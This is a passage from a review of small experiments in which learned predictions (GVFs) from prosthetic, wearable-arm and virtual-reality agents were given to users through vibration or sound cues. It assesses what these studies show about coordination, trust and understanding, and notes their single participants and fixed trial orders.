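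A different person, also without an amputation, tested whether it helped to feel the prediction. In three-minute trials, he swung the arm from side to side and opened or closed its gripper at each end. He did four trials with each of four methods: the fixed list, the reordered list, the reordered list with automatic switching, and the reordered list with both automatic switching and a vibration on his forearm. The vibration's frequency rose with the prediction, so he could feel a switch coming.

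In the trial reported in detail, the arm switched by itself 12 times with the vibration and once without it. Without the vibration, the participant probably kept switching before the arm could. He also made more errors, often because he was unsure whether the arm was about to switch. Across all the trials, the vibration reduced the number of switches he had to make himself, and he completed the task more often. He spent about as much time switching as he did with the reordered list alone.

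*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* cites this experiment as evidence that people distrust systems with hidden predictions. But Edwards and colleagues described uncertainty about when the arm would switch, and did not measure trust. The experiment also had only one participant, so it can't support a claim about what people consistently said. The evidence that the vibration improved coordination is better, though it also comes from one person.

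The participant added that he needed the vibration less once the arm switched reliably, because he could anticipate the switching. Showing a person the agent's predictions may therefore be most useful while they are still learning how the agent behaves.

### Feeling a collision before it happens

In *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*, Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014) tested a wearable robotic third arm. Parker's *Learning to Partner* (2024) includes a fuller account, first published in 2019, of the same work. Both accounts describe the same procedure and five participants without amputations, so they are best counted as one study.

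The researchers mounted the arm on a mannequin, and each participant used a joystick to move the arm from side to side. Participants had to get close to the two walls of a 27-centimetre box, in turn, without hitting them hard. A GVF predicted the load on the shoulder motor over the next 0.6 seconds. This load rises when the arm pushes against a wall. The GVF learned for five minutes while the participant deliberately pushed the arm against both walls, and then the researchers switched learning off.

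Participants then put on a blindfold, listened to music that masked the sound of the arm, and did the task for five minutes under each of three conditions:

1. no feedback
2. a vibration near the shoulder when the measured load passed a threshold
3. the same vibration when the predicted load passed a threshold

The average load was significantly lower when the vibration was based on the prediction than when it was based on the measured load (p = 0.038) or when there was no feedback (p = 0.031). The difference between measured-load feedback and no feedback was not significant. That makes sense, because a vibration based on the measured load starts only after the arm has hit the wall.

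Everyone did the conditions in the same order, with the prediction last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A low load also doesn't prove that someone did the task well, since a person who turned back halfway to the wall would also have a low load. Participants spent more time near the middle of the box when they had the prediction. However, Parker also observed them stopping the arm so that it only lightly touched the wall, which suggests they weren't simply staying away from it.

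Parker and colleagues expect that people will accept a prosthesis more readily if it communicates what it has learned. The experiment measured load and position, so it can't confirm this.

### Cues in virtual reality

*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* also cites a 2019 experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which people foraged for objects in virtual reality. Sound cues conveyed the agent's prediction of each object's value, and people reportedly foraged better with them. The paper summarizes the experiment in one sentence, without giving the number of participants, what the cues were compared with, or any result about trust in the agent. The summary is therefore weak evidence that the cues improve foraging or trust.

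*Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) examined trust more closely, but its only participant was a member of the research team. In the virtual task, he stood in a small warm circle while a gauge filled with heat. The gauge took about 27 seconds to fill, and a full gauge was worth one point. About every 20 seconds, a cold wind blew for 4 seconds and emptied the gauge if he was still in its path.

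The agent used a GVF to predict the wind and vibrated one of his hand controllers when the prediction passed a threshold. It learned from scratch in each five-minute trial, so its warnings improved while he was relying on them. Brenneis and colleagues ran 90 trials to compare two agents with no agent when the wind came at fixed, drifting or random intervals.

The agents differed only in how they represented the time since the last wind. One divided it into equal half-second steps. The other used steps that grew longer, so its timing was coarser when the wind was due, but it learned faster. When the wind came at fixed intervals, the coarser agent gave useful warnings after the second wind, and the agent with equal steps only after the sixth or seventh, nearly halfway through the trial.

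Neither agent significantly changed how many points the participant earned. When the intervals were fixed, he spent less time in the wind with either agent than without one. When they were random, he spent less time in the wind with the coarse agent than with the fine agent or none, but he also gained less heat. The warnings seem to have made him more cautious.

The evidence about trust comes mainly from the participant's notes. He trusted an agent more if it was right early in the trial, and once he trusted it, he could let his mind wander. Brenneis and colleagues suggest that how quickly an agent learns may matter more for trust than how accurate it eventually becomes. If so, a person could lose trust in an agent before it had learned to predict well, even if its predictions would be better in the long run.

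Trust is harder to infer from what he did. He collected a point between the warning and the wind 14 times, which looks like confidence in the agent's timing. Thirteen of those times were with the coarse agent, but its warnings came earlier, so he had more time to take the risk. He also often left the circle before the fine agent's warning, which may only mean that the warning came too late to wait for.

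Brenneis and colleagues propose giving people a second, demanding task while they gather heat. The more attention people give the second task, the more they must be relying on the agent to keep time. This would measure reliance without depending on what people say about their trust.

### Understanding a prediction or learning a cue

A person can benefit from a prediction without understanding it. In the third-arm experiment, the prediction depended only on the arm's position and direction of movement. Because learning was off during the test, the vibration always started in the same places, and participants only had to learn to stop when they felt it. If an engineer had programmed the vibration to start in those places, it would have felt the same. The GVF's practical advantage was that nobody had to program in the locations of the walls.

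The difference would matter if someone moved a wall. A participant who had learned only to stop at the vibration would still stop in the old place or, if the wall was now closer, hit it before feeling any vibration. One who understood that the prediction came from earlier experience would know that the arm had to learn again. Moving a wall would be a simple test of understanding, but the researchers kept the walls in place.

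The virtual-reality participant did more than respond to a cue. When a warning came too late to be useful, he used it as a "checksum" on his own counting. He also considered both how full the gauge was and how long the wind usually took to follow a warning. But he already knew the task and how GVF agents learn. Brenneis and colleagues expect that newcomers would at first be learning the task at the same time as the agent.

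According to a chapter of Parker's thesis, people often expect a machine to work in a fixed way, and keeping track of how it is changing can add to their mental effort. The added effort may be temporary, since the virtual-reality participant reported less effort once he trusted the agent.

Towers and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking people to identify a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal. The prosthesis and third-arm experiments included no comparable question. A later experiment in Parker's thesis came closer to testing understanding by combining interviews with measurements of gaze and movement. Participants used a simulated prosthesis to move cups of different stiffness, and one group received feedback based on predictions while another received direct feedback. The timing of people's glances towards or away from an object may reveal what they expect the device to do. Parker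 concludes from the thesis as a whole that signals that adapt during use could encourage people to engage more deeply with a device, which would be valuable but is not the same as understanding or trusting it.

### Predictions without certainty

In the prosthesis, third-arm and wind experiments, people received a prediction, or a cue based on one, but no separate indication of the agent's certainty. The vibration before an automatic switch came closest, because it conveyed a probability. A strong vibration meant that the user was likely to accept the switch. Because the predictions started at 0, a weak vibration could mean either that the user usually rejected a switch in that position or that the arm had no experience of it.

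The wind task shows why a person might want to know whether a warning is unreliable because of randomness or because the agent has had too little experience. With random intervals, the calm lasted anywhere from 12 to 22 seconds, so even a fully trained agent couldn't time its warning exactly. At the start of a trial with fixed intervals, the warnings were unreliable only because the agent had seen too few winds. Although the vibration felt the same in both cases, the participant should always leave himself a margin in the first and count for himself in the second until the agent improves.

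Edwards and colleagues suggest using confidence measures like those in *Introspective Agents* to set the threshold for automatic switching. Edwards also suggests that the arm could return to the fixed list until it is confident enough to reorder the options, much as some robots ask for help when uncertain. Neither proposal would show the user the arm's confidence, though a return to the familiar order would be a sign that its predictions were not yet reliable.
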